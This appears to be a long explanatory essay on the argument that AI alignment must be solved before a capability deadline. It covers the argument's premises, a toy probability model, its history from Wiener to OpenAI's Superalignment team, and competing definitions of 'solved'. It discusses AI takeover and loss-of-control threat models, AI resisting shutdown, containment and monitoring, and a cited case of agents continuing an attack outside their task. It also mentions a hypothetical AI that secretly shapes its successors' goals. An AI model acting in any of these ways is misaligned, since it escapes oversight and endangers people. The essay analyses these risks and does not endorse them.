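# The argument that AI alignment must be solved before a capability deadline

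## What does the argument say, and what must be true for it to work?

The deadline argument starts from the premise that artificial intelligence (AI) systems are becoming more capable every year. At some level of capability, a system that pursued the wrong goals could do irreversible damage. People must therefore learn how to give AI systems the right goals before any system reaches that level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom summarized the idea as "philosophy with a deadline".

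*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), from the governance team of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that humanity is on course to build advanced AI without first solving critical safety problems, and that failing to solve them "in time" could lead to harm up to and including human extinction. Many AI researchers share some of the worry. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal also from MIRI, cites a 2023 survey of people from the top AI conferences. Of those who answered, 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, assuming AI comes to outperform humans at every task. A person can fear a catastrophe without believing in a deadline, but the deadline argument adds claims about timing and the chance of repair, and most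 of the dispute concerns those.

### The basic terms

*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, even when it could get away with doing otherwise. That last condition matters for the deadline argument because a system that behaves well only because people can switch it off is safe only while they can do so. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) distinguishes two main ways to fail. Developers may specify the wrong goal, or they may specify the right one and still end up with a system that has learned to pursue something else. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, gives a recent example of misalignment in which OpenAI's agents, while attacking the company Hugging Face, noted that the attack was outside their intended task and continued.

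*Transformative AI* is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser wrote that most readers took the phrase to mean something much smaller than he and his colleagues at that grantmaking organisation intended. He charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history, and they changed far more after the industrial revolution than around the Black Death or the two world wars.

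*Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every intellectual task. *Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. The usual reason for expecting a short takeoff is that AI systems can do AI research, so each improvement speeds up the next. MIRI's essay *The Problem* predicts that human-level systems will lead to superintelligence quickly. Barnett and Scher allow up to a decade but think it could go much faster. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that it would take 1.5 years at full speed to go from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that dominates top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. Gan (2026) bases an economic model on this estimate in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. A shorter takeoff leaves people less time between the first signs of trouble and the arrival of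 systems they cannot stop.

### The premises

Written out in full, the deadline argument has five premises.

1. **Threshold.** AI will reach a capability threshold, a level of ability at which unaligned systems could cause irreversible catastrophe.
2. **Finish line.** There is such a state as having solved alignment, and people could recognise it on reaching it.
3. **Separability.** Researchers can reach that state by working apart from the dangerous systems, before anyone builds them.
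4. **Fixed date.** The date of the threshold is exogenous, which means that the people planning around it cannot change it.
5. **No second chance.** Once an unaligned system is past the threshold, nobody gets an opportunity to correct the mistake.

Therefore people must solve alignment before AI reaches the threshold.

The threshold and the lack of a second chance create the danger. If either were missing, a late solution to alignment would be harmful, but people would survive to use it. The finish line and separability make it possible to solve alignment first. If researchers could learn to align dangerous systems only by studying them, the danger would instead support the conclusion that nobody should build them. The fixed date creates the deadline. Without it, the argument shows only that alignment must come before the threshold, and people could keep to that order by postponing the threshold.

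The threshold may come before superintelligence. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) argue in *AI Survival Stories* that systems of roughly human-level intelligence could threaten humanity's existence. The premise about second chances contains two claims. The first is that an unaligned system past the threshold would act catastrophically, and the second is that people would then be unable to stop it. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), defends the second claim by arguing that a system smarter than any human would have anticipated that people might try to turn it off, and prepared for it. This leaves open how likely the system is to misbehave. Barnett and Scher regard loss of control as the default outcome if superintelligence arrives soon, but others could accept Turner's argument and still think that outcome much less likely. Writers who accept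 both claims call the moment when safety first depends on them the "first critical try".

A comparison with a simpler argument helps to show what the deadline version takes for granted. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne start from two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Neither premise mentions a date. The philosophers then describe four "survival stories" in which one premise or the other turns out false:

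- scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful;
- humanity bans the research;
- powerful systems have goals that lead them to leave humanity alone;
- people reliably detect and disable any system with the goal of destroying humanity.

Of the four stories, only the one about goals concerns alignment. The deadline argument's premises rule out the other three, which is how it concludes that alignment "must" be solved first. The threshold premise rules out the scientific barrier, the fixed date rules out the ban, and the lack of a second chance rules out detection and disabling. Cappelen and his co-authors see serious obstacles to these alternatives. A ban would need worldwide agreement even though each party has an interest in the benefits of advanced AI, and arbitrarily powerful systems would need arbitrarily reliable safeguards. But these obstacles don't make the alternatives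 impossible, so anyone who gives a ban or good oversight a fair chance of working should drop the "must" and say that solving alignment first would greatly improve humanity's prospects.

### Three conclusions that people run together

Writers draw at least three pieces of advice from this reasoning: to start alignment work now, to finish it before the threshold, and not to build until it is finished. Each requires different premises, and an argument for one can easily be mistaken for an argument for another.

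"Start now" assumes the least, since it requires only a reasonable chance that the threshold will arrive within the time the research takes. Turner points out that alignment may need many years of serial research, in which each step depends on the one before, and a larger staff later could not make up for a late start on such work. The advice does not require a fixed date or even a complete solution, since a partial one may be better than none. But the problem's importance alone does not justify starting now, as a survey of AI researchers shows. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 54% of respondents called alignment a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% called it harder or much harder than other problems in AI. Yet respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than those other problems. Someone who placed the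 threshold far in the future could consistently hold all these opinions. The answers predate the systems of 2025 and 2026, so they are a poor guide to what researchers think now.

The deadline argument proper is the "finish before" claim. Turner explicitly argues that people must solve alignment before they train "transformatively smart AI agents", because extinction rules out trial and error. He adds that a company can deploy impressive AI systems without having solved alignment. If he is right, commercial success is weak evidence that a developer has solved the problem, and the market will not halt development when a solution becomes necessary.

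The advice "do not build until finished" goes further. Barnett and Scher call for a worldwide halt before AI reaches dangerous levels, possibly for decades, until there are robust solutions to the technical problems. They concede that the political will for this does not currently exist, so they mainly ask governments to build the means to halt, which they call an Off Switch. Advice not to build is hard to reconcile with the premise of a fixed date, because it would be pointless if nobody could change the date.

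Whether the date is fixed depends on who is deciding. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes the developers who worry about catastrophe and race anyway as stuck in a collective action problem. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, has indicated that he takes part because he believes superintelligence would come without him. Each developer treats the date as given, and may be nearly right to do so, but all the developers and their governments could move it together. A researcher choosing a project can therefore accept the date as fixed, but a diplomat drafting a treaty would be mistaken to do the same, because a treaty could change the date.

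### A model with two clocks

A small model makes it easier to see how much each premise contributes. It is only an illustration, because the inputs are invented and nobody knows the true ones.

Suppose that researchers take 15 years on average to solve alignment, and that AI takes 10 years on average to reach the capability threshold. The two times are independent, and each follows an exponential distribution, which means that until the event happens, the chance of it happening in the next month is the same however long it has already taken. Suppose also that humanity is safe if alignment is solved first, and that the result is catastrophe if it isn't.

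In such a race, each clock's chance of ringing first is its rate divided by the sum of the rates. The rates are 1/15 per year for alignment and 1/10 per year for capability, so alignment comes first with probability (1/15) / (1/15 + 1/10) = 10/25, or 40%. The chance of catastrophe is the remaining 60%. The 40% comes entirely from uncertainty about the dates, because alignment would always come second if the clocks were certain to ring after exactly 15 and 10 years.

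To relax the fixed date, suppose that governments postpone the threshold by five years while alignment research continues at its old pace. Catastrophe then requires that alignment be unsolved at the original threshold, which has a probability of 60%, and stay unsolved for another five years, which has a probability of e^(−5/15), about 72%. Alignment comes first with probability 1 − 0.6·e^(−5/15), or 57%.

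If instead the date stays the same but people can catch and correct half of the failures, alignment still comes first only 40% of the time, but the chance of catastrophe drops from 60% to 30%. This relaxes the premise that there is no second chance. With these inputs, a delay alone would have to last a little over ten years (15·ln 2), rather than five, to reduce the risk as much.

| Version of the model | Premise it relaxes | Alignment comes first | Catastrophe |
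|---|---|---|---|
| Original race | none | 40% | 60% |
| Five-year delay | fixed date | 57% | 43% |
| People correct half of the failures | no second chance | 40% | 30% |
| Delay and correction together | both of these | 57% | 21% |

The remaining premises are built into the model. A clock that rings once represents the premise that there is a finish line, and the independence of the clocks represents separability. Dropping separability changes the results in both of the ways it can be done. If capable AI systems are good research assistants and alignment work goes twice as fast during the five extra years, the chance that alignment comes first rises to 1 − 0.6·e^(−10/15), or 69%. If researchers can solve alignment only by studying systems past the threshold, alignment can never come first, and no delay helps.

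Under the exponential distribution, the expected wait after ten years of work without a solution is still 15 years, as if nobody had learned anything. Gan's model avoids this by treating safety as a stock of knowledge that grows with research and lowers the monthly risk of an irreversible loss of human control. Gan also uses "deadline" differently, to mean how long a leading developer can delay before a rival catches up, which he sets at 12 months. In his main scenario, a takeoff at full speed lasts 18 months and has a 75% probability of ending in catastrophe. Without protection, the final system's monthly risk would be about 57 times the regulator's limit, so research has to halve the risk nearly six times. If the developer devoted all its computing power to safety, that would take about 17 of the 30 months available. These figures depend on the AI Futures Project's judgments, and Gan stresses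 that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides.

### Who rejects which premise

Each premise has critics. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts the usual picture of a sudden takeover with an "accumulative" one, in which AI gradually erodes economic and political structures until some event triggers an irreversible collapse. A single threshold is hard to identify in that picture. Großmann rejects the finish line. He argues that human values do not give developers one stable target and that no general method can guarantee a system will meet a target in open-ended use, so safety is continuing work. He also gives a reason to doubt separability: using AI may change the preferences by which people judge it, and nobody can finish adapting to that in advance. Friederich and Dung, in *Against the Manhattan project framing of AI alignment* (2026), question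 both premises by doubting that alignment is all-or-nothing, mainly technical, or realistically achievable. Barnett and Scher reject the fixed date for the world as a whole, and so does Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who in Gan's account thinks that slower progress could give safety work another year or two. On second chances, *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines whether the standard arguments that advanced AI would be hard to switch off support fears of an existential catastrophe. Friederich and Dung fear that talk of "solving" alignment pushes society to develop AI faster than is responsible, while Großmann fears that waiting for a solution that may never come will delay protective measures people already need.

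## Where did the idea of a deadline for alignment come from?

The premises of the deadline argument appeared at different times. People have worried since the first learning programs that they might not be able to correct a machine in time, but for decades nobody proposed a research agenda to address this or set a deadline. Researchers began proposing an agenda in the 2000s, and in 2023 a leading AI company gave itself four years to complete one.

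### From Wiener's machines to Good's last invention

The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that a machine could escape human control just by being faster than people, even if it was no more intelligent. Checkers programs of the time could already beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of training. If people understand what a machine is doing only after it has finished, their criticism comes too late. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which bankrupts its owner with unsaleable stock before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He concluded that when a machine acts too quickly and irrevocably for anyone to intervene, people had better be sure beforehand that its purpose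 is the one they want and not "merely a colorful imitation of it".

Wiener also described a case in which nobody could learn from failure. He thought it likely that learning machines would one day help decide when to launch a nuclear war. Such a machine could not train on real wars, because enough of them to teach it anything would probably wipe out humanity. It would have to train on war games, and if the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win under those rules but sacrifice national survival. This example is close to the premise that there is no second chance. But each of Wiener's machines has its own deadline, the moment when someone switches it on. For machines in general, he asked only that human understanding develop in step with their performance.

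The British statistician I. J. Good replaced these many deadlines with one event. In a paper usually dated to 1965, Good (1966) imagined an "ultraintelligent machine", roughly what is now called superintelligence. It would design still better machines and set off an "intelligence explosion". He reasoned that the first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

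In Good's proviso, people learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, so the solution comes after the threshold. The proviso is easy to misread as an early statement of the deadline argument, which requires a solution before it. Good also wanted an ultraintelligent machine built early, and his opening sentence claims that human survival depends on it. An article in Gizmodo points out that people who quote Good tend to leave out both that sentence and the proviso.

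A timeline in Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) shows how Good's views changed. In 1959 Good wrote that the important thing would be to give such machines the aim of serving human beings. In 1970 he proposed an association to study the subject and hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980. That may be the first date anyone put on the problem, though it was only a date for discussing it. By 1982 he was considering building the machine first and asking it for the answers, an approach he said "cannot be ruled out" because philosophers had failed to solve their problems in 2,500 years.

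### The Singularity Institute's list of problems

A research programme with a deadline took shape at the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called the goal "Friendly AI". His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) described the design features and cognitive architecture that he thought would produce a benevolent mind. Friendliness requires more than alignment as defined in the previous section, because a system can faithfully do what its developers intend without being good for humanity. A researcher who wants to guarantee that a system is good for humanity has to work out what that means.

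The Institute also took a position on whether anyone could postpone the date. The contents list of a draft that Yudkowsky circulated for comment marks regulation and relinquishment (giving up the technology) with minus signs, and selective support for particular projects with a plus. In a later paper by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the Institute preferred Friendly AI to a treaty that it thought would be hard to enforce. The premise of a fixed date therefore began partly as a judgment about politics, which political change could overturn. MIRI now campaigns for an international halt.

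Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, argued for starting early. Some people told him that Friendly AI could wait because AI did not yet exist. He called this "misguided or downright suicidal", arguing that people had rarely seen past technological revolutions coming. He also did not think money could make up for a late start. If a foundation offered a hundred million dollars for Friendly AI, he predicted, a thousand scientists would rewrite their grant proposals to mention it without becoming interested in the problem. He later made a stronger argument in "AGI Ruin" (2022), that alignment must succeed on the first critical try.

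By 2012 the Institute's writers were stating the deadline outright. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm discussed the proposal to make an AI want what people want before it improves itself beyond their control, and warned that it is difficult to specify what people want. In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that there was a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100 and that vastly superhuman AI could well follow. That deadline was loose, but it fell within the lifetimes of some people already alive. They wrote that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion might destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would bring enormous benefits.

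Muehlhauser's essay *So You Want to Save the World*, also from 2012, lists what had to be done. For the "technological Singularity" to go well, it argues, people must first solve a particular set of problems in mathematics, computer science and philosophy. Muehlhauser sorted them into safe architectures, safe goals and strategy. They include:

- how an agent that rewrites its own decision-making can be sure that the new version will serve its goals at least as well;
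- how an agent can keep the same goals when its picture of the world changes so much that the old goals no longer refer to anything in it;
- whose values an AI should extrapolate, and whether different people's values would converge;
- how to compare outcomes in a universe that may be infinite.

It is odd to set a deadline for an agenda like this. Muehlhauser admitted that many of the problems had not yet been stated precisely, and that working out how to state them was part of the research. He thought researchers might fail to solve the problems of value "in time", and suggested that they might instead need a theory of how an AI should act while uncertain about morality. He left open which problems people had to solve and which they could hand to an AI, a question Good had raised in 1982. He also asked whether the next ten years would yield more progress if researchers started at once or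 if the community first spent seven years gathering money and people.

### Bostrom's "Philosophy with a deadline"

Nick Bostrom gave the idea its name in chapter 15 of *Superintelligence* (2014). The chapter opens with a joke that a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, shows that the winner was capable of doing something important and didn't. The mathematician Olle Häggström quotes the passage at length and defends it in *Superintelligence odds and ends V* (2014), where he warns already angry colleagues that the joke introduces a serious argument about the value of research.

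Bostrom begins by arguing that a discovery usually just makes a result available sooner, because somebody else would have found it later. The discovery's value is therefore the value of having the result in the meantime. Proving a celebrated theorem with no immediate use may add very little value, even if the theorem is profound and the proof brilliant. An earlier solution is worth a great deal only if people use it at once, or if it supports further work that is important and urgent.

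Bostrom next argues that superintelligent machines, or even moderately enhanced humans, would be better than today's thinkers at fundamental questions in science and philosophy. People who care about those questions therefore have reason to leave them to these more capable successors. But humanity may never have such successors, or may have ones that do not share its interests, and today's thinkers cannot leave the work of preventing either outcome to them. He concludes that some of the best minds should turn from timeless problems to this work.

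A deadline changes the value of making a discovery sooner. Suppose a solution is worth V if it arrives before the capability threshold and nothing if it arrives afterwards. Finding it sooner then helps only if the threshold falls between the new date and the old one, so the expected gain is V multiplied by the probability that it does. In the earlier model, the threshold arrives after ten years on average and follows an exponential distribution. Moving the solution from year 12 to year 10 therefore has a probability of e^(−1) − e^(−1.2), or about 7%, of making the difference, while moving it from year 40 to year 38 has a probability of about 0.4%. For an ordinary theorem that is equally valuable every year, both improvements would be worth two years of use.

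Bostrom's conclusion is more modest than the phrase "philosophy with a deadline" suggests. In a footnote, he denies that everyone should abandon pure mathematics or philosophy, and limits his advice to some of the best minds "at the margin". His reasoning supports starting early on alignment, but does not establish that researchers can finish or that people cannot change the date. In his 2026 work on timing, Bostrom himself examines how long a delay would be worthwhile. *Superintelligence 29*, a 2015 reading-group guide by Katja Grace, lists the chapter's two main recommendations as strategic analysis and building a capable base of supporters, with technical safety research further down the list.

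Häggström accepted the argument but found a puzzle in it. His friends Svante Linusson and Johan Wästlund announced a proof of Parisi's conjecture on the same day as another group, which had used a different method. Suppose that the two efforts were independent, that a second proof adds nothing (an assumption Häggström calls "plain false"), and that without either proof the next would have taken ten years. By Bostrom's measure each paper is worthless, since the other would have provided the result on the same day. Yet together they brought the result forward by ten years. This is more of a problem for dividing credit afterwards than for making a decision in advance. If two independent teams each have a 50% chance of solving alignment in time, the second raises the chance that at least one succeeds from 50% to 75%, even though its work is redundant if both do.

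A commenter on Häggström's post raised a stronger objection. Mathematical results are useful through their connections with other results, and nobody can tell in advance when those connections will matter. The Perron–Frobenius theorem was about a century old when Google's founders built their search engine on it. The commenter argued that the theorem could have come fifty years later without harm, but not two hundred, and that nobody could have known beforehand how urgent it was. Häggström replied that researchers have to set priorities under uncertainty anyway. That is true, and alignment has a more obvious claim to urgency than most mathematics, but the same objection applies to choosing which alignment problems to work on first. Several items on Muehlhauser's list, such as how an agent should reason about its own future versions, were urgent only if AI developers were going to build the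 kind of systems he had in mind.

### Too early, or too hard?

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, thought the effort was premature. In an interview that Grace's guide reproduces, he said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He thought both might be serious problems in hundreds of years, but he did not know how to work on either productively now. He pointed out that translation programs had read far more text than any human could and still translated worse than people who had read a fraction of it, which suggested to him that human-level AI would need quite different algorithms.

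Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, had already replied to the claim that it was too soon to work on alignment. They argued that commercial incentives favour speed over safety and that scientific curiosity can overwhelm caution. They quoted J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the development of the atomic bomb, on how scientists go ahead with whatever is "technically sweet" and argue about its use afterwards. These motives explain why people might not stop to solve the problem later, but Ng's stronger point was that nobody could make progress on it yet. Their only answer to that was a list of questions to start on, such as how to confine a powerful AI and how to extract consistent goals from inconsistent human behaviour.

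One reader in the discussion under *Superintelligence 29* found Ng's position fairly reasonable for technical work but saw a flaw in his comparison with overcrowding on Mars. Overcrowding would be obvious, whereas the point at which alignment research becomes feasible might not be, and it might come too late for the research to finish. The reader suggested that sceptics name in advance a trigger for starting the research, such as a test of human-like performance or an expert forecast. This would let an AI researcher dismiss the problem for now without committing to dismiss it forever.

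In 2013 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had contributed to the Institute's work on decision theory, raised a different doubt from inside the movement in *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame*. He took the "outside view", judging the project by how similar ones had gone, and noted that philosophers had fully solved almost none of their significant problems. Yet a Friendly AI design would rest on many philosophical assumptions, some of which might then govern the world permanently. Carl Shulman, a researcher associated with MIRI, expected a good team to demand very high standards of proof and to abandon any design it could not show to be safe. Dai asked how a team could meet those standards, and why it should aim for them if it could not.

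Some readers answered that philosophy's record looks poor because solved problems leave the field and become sciences. Dai replied that most of those problems had solutions people could check by proof or experiment, and that the problems in Friendly AI did not seem to. Yudkowsky suggested that the true answers to hard philosophical questions should be short once the confusion was gone. Dai pointed out that a short answer can still be hard to find, as with the open question in computer science of whether P equals NP, which has a one-word answer. He was less afraid that MIRI would fail than that it would get the answers wrong and believe it had succeeded. A team working to a deadline is particularly prone to that mistake because it has a reason to want to finish.

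Another commenter argued that developers did not need to solve such problems. They could aim for AI that pursued what people would want after thinking for longer, or that left its owners in control and free to make further choices. Most of the questions about how to build it would then be empirical, though hard to test, and people could go on arguing about ethics afterwards. Dai was unconvinced, because he thought that formalising what it means to have "thought longer" would raise philosophical problems again, and that developers with simpler goals would overtake the careful ones. But anyone who accepted the proposal could leave most philosophical problems until after the threshold.

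### OpenAI sets itself four years

OpenAI made that shift explicit on 5 July 2023, when it announced a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. OpenAI wrote that superintelligence could arrive within the decade, and the team aimed to solve the core technical challenges of aligning it in four years, or by July 2027. OpenAI asked how people could make systems much smarter than themselves follow human intent, whereas Muehlhauser had asked whose values an AI should have. It called this fundamentally a machine learning problem and invited machine learning experts who had never worked on alignment to join.

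The plan was to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then use large amounts of computing power to run it at scale. It had three parts:

1. develop a training method that works on tasks too hard for people to judge, partly by using AI systems to help evaluate other AI systems;
2. check the resulting model by automatically searching for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in its internal workings;
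3. test the whole process by deliberately training misaligned models and seeing whether the checks catch them.

This is a cautious version of Good's 1982 suggestion. OpenAI would give the hardest work to a machine that people could still supervise, before anyone built a superintelligence. The plan therefore depended on AI becoming able to do alignment research before it became too dangerous to use for that work. OpenAI also addressed part of Dai's worry by requiring a solution to come with evidence and arguments that could convince the wider research community. This meant a team could no longer declare the problem solved by itself, though the experts it convinced could still be wrong.

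The team's best-known result, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (December 2023), illustrates what the change to engineering meant in practice. People supervising a superintelligence would be weaker than the system they were training, so the researchers studied a similar situation with existing models. They fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a much weaker model, at about the level of GPT-2. With their best method, GPT-4 performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks, well above its supervisor but below what it could do with correct labels. The method worked less well on the human preference data that companies use to train chat assistants. The researchers also cautioned that GPT-4 had already learned from human writing how people do such tasks, an advantage that a system with superhuman abilities might lack. The experiment did not resolve the philosophical questions, but it provided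 a measured result that later experiments could try to improve.

OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by the time of the announcement, to be used over the four years. This was a large commitment for safety research, but the amount was fixed, so its share of the company's resources would shrink as OpenAI bought more computing power. *Fortune*, citing unnamed sources, reported that the team never received anything close to the promised amount. Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team ten months into the four years, moving its remaining members to other research groups. Leike wrote that his team had been struggling for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The plan never had a proper trial, so it remains unknown whether four years would have been enough.

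## What would count as having solved alignment?

A deadline is useful only if people can tell whether they have met it, so the deadline argument needs a definition of "solved". Some writers would be satisfied if anyone were left alive, while others want an AI that shares the values humanity would reach after long reflection. A stricter definition makes it less likely that researchers can finish in time, while a looser one leaves more for people to do afterwards.

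### The survival standard

In "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky sets a very low bar for solving alignment. He would accept a powerful AI that completed an enormous engineering task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He does not require a proof that the AI is aligned, or that it have exactly human values. If there are survivors, he counts the problem as solved, whatever method the developers used. But they must have good reason beforehand to believe that the system won't kill everyone, so luck doesn't count. He also thinks that a solution exists, and writes that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future.

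The bar is low for the AI's values but high for its capability. A system too weak to hurt anyone does not pass, because another developer would soon build a dangerous one. Yudkowsky compares such a system to a sponge, which is very safe but prevents nothing. The AI has to be able to perform a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His example is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI, which he uses to show how much power such an act would take. He does not recommend it, and he admits that every pivotal act he knows of is politically unacceptable.

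### Solving, handling and avoiding the problem

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, starts from two goals. The first is safety, which he defines as avoiding a "loss of control", in which AIs that seek power in unintended ways become the dominant actors on the planet and leave people sidelined or dead. The second is access to the main benefits of superintelligence. He considers alignment solved if developers achieve both goals by building superintelligent agents and learning to use their main abilities safely.

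They could also *handle* the problem by building superintelligent agents but using them only where it is safe, for example to do mathematics in a locked-down environment. Or they could *avoid* it by not building such agents at all, as everyone does today. Either way, people might still get most of the benefits from narrower systems, from AIs only somewhat better than humans, or from enhanced human minds. Carlsmith would give up some of the benefits to avoid losing control.

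Carlsmith's standard is stricter than Yudkowsky's in one way and looser in another. If AIs took over and kept people alive but powerless, Yudkowsky's standard would be met and Carlsmith's would not. On the other hand, a developer could solve alignment in Carlsmith's sense while a rival's AI was already loose and about to take over. He accepts this, and distinguishes his definition from several more exacting ones:

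- near-term safety, which means avoiding loss of control for roughly the first few decades of superintelligence;
- safety at all scales, which means being able to continue safely to the most powerful AI that anyone could ever build;
- fully competitive safety, which means doing so cheaply enough to keep up with even the most reckless developers;
- permanent safety, which means that loss of control never happens;
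- complete alignment, which means that the AIs fully share the values people would endorse after unlimited reflection.

He sees no need to work out now how to control the most powerful AI possible, because people could ask the first safe superintelligence for help. If its best effort could not make a stronger system safe, people working alone would not have done better.

Carlsmith's definition also doesn't specify the AI's motives. A system that behaves well partly because people have limited its options could meet it. This differs from the usual meaning of alignment, which depends on what a system would do if it could get away with misbehaving.

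### An AI that can take over the research

Human researchers may be able to stop earlier if later AI systems can help. Carlsmith, in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, includes automated alignment researchers among intermediate milestones, and in 2023 OpenAI's Superalignment team was aiming to build one. By this standard, people have finished their part once they have an AI capable enough to do the remaining work and trustworthy enough to rely on for the results. Carlsmith thinks such an AI could fall short of full superintelligence.

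The AI's motives matter because it would be designing its own successors. An AI that secretly wanted those successors to share its goals could still produce research that looked excellent, so Carlsmith requires that it also want to keep later systems safe and useful. In earlier notes for *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, he suggests that an "honest question-answerer" would probably be enough, if people let AI systems act only when the answers were satisfactory. This proposal is attractive because honesty is a much narrower target than human values. But people would have to distinguish honest answers from convincing ones on questions they could not answer themselves, and an honest AI could still be wrong.

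In a post reported in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, OpenAI wrote that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely". This condition is sensible, but it assumes that people will be able to tell when they have met it.

### A safety case for each training run

One way to know whether alignment has been solved is the safety case, a method from older industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at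 tasks. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability.

The guidelines are quite specific. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three main parts:

- **Alignment training.** Developers clean up their training data and avoid rewarding models for cheating. They also track whether a model recognises that it is being tested.
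- **Containment.** They attack their own sandboxes, the isolated environments in which models train, using partly trained versions of the same models. They store records of what agents do in a form that nobody can alter.
- **Monitoring.** A live system looks for misaligned actions and alerts a person on call.

According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, a training run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time. Several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, should each be able to veto a run.

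This gives developers something they can check, but a run can pass without anyone having solved alignment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) explains that the company relies heavily on sandboxing and security during research because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". In Carlsmith's terms, this is handling the problem. It works only while the system cannot break out of its containment, and the deadline argument is about systems that may be able to. The September guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not later use of the model inside or outside the company. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, considered them far better than existing practice, but did not think following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He wanted developers to treat a misaligned attempt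 as an incident even when a safeguard stopped it.

Tests of a model alone may not provide enough evidence for a safety case. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) describes two hypothetical medical services that use the same model. One passes on the model's first answer about a drug interaction. The other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medications and allergies first. The second is much safer, but tests of the model alone cannot distinguish them. The paper also reports an experiment with three frontier models in four set-ups. A set-up designed to help users check the answers raised one model's score to the maximum and had no effect on another's. The experiment concerned ordinary helpfulness, so it is not direct evidence about catastrophe. But a model's tools and permissions also affect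 how much damage it can do, so developers need to specify them in the safety case and revise it when they change.

### Full alignment with human values

Complete alignment is the most ambitious candidate. Carlsmith traces its appeal to an older view that nobody could contain a superintelligence or correct it once it was running. It would pursue its goals to the extreme, and if those goals were even slightly wrong, the future would contain almost nothing of value. If so, only an AI with exactly the right values would be safe. Carlsmith doubts several of these steps. He thinks that restricting an AI's options and giving it firm rules, such as not lying, would probably help, and that people should not give up on being able to shut it down.

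Complete alignment would also be hard to verify. Anyone checking for it would need to know what people would value after unlimited reflection, and perhaps what makes a value correct. One commenter on *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* was too uncertain about that last question to want humanity to "bet the universe" on any one theory. Wei Dai had a similar fear in 2013, that a team would get the philosophy wrong and believe it had succeeded.

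### Großmann's case against a finish line

MIRI calls for halting AI development until alignment is solved. Großmann objects to the underlying idea that people could solve the problem once and then safely resume. He makes three claims, and how strong they are depends on the definition of "solved."

**The target is contested and changes over time.** Developers have to decide what to align an AI with, find out what people really want, and keep up as those wants change. Großmann shows that even a small task involves disputed choices. One method for removing bias from language software deletes the association between "receptionist" and "female" but keeps the one between "queen" and "female", so somebody had to judge which was a stereotype. New facts can also change what people want from an AI. Helping a drug company optimise how a protein binds may be harmless until a pathogen appears that relies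 on a similar interaction. Developers also can't wait and judge alignment by its results. If an AI had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000, its makers would have had no reason to object, and harm from transformers decades later would not show that the AI had been misaligned.

This is a serious problem for complete alignment. Großmann finds the proposal to align AI with principles that come out of a fair process more plausible than assuming one correct set of values, but people would then have to agree on what makes a process fair. The survival standard is much less vulnerable, because almost everyone agrees in advance that an AI should not kill everyone. Carlsmith similarly says of loss of control that designers may not have foreseen a situation in which their instructions imply that the AI should kill all humans, but they clearly did not intend it.

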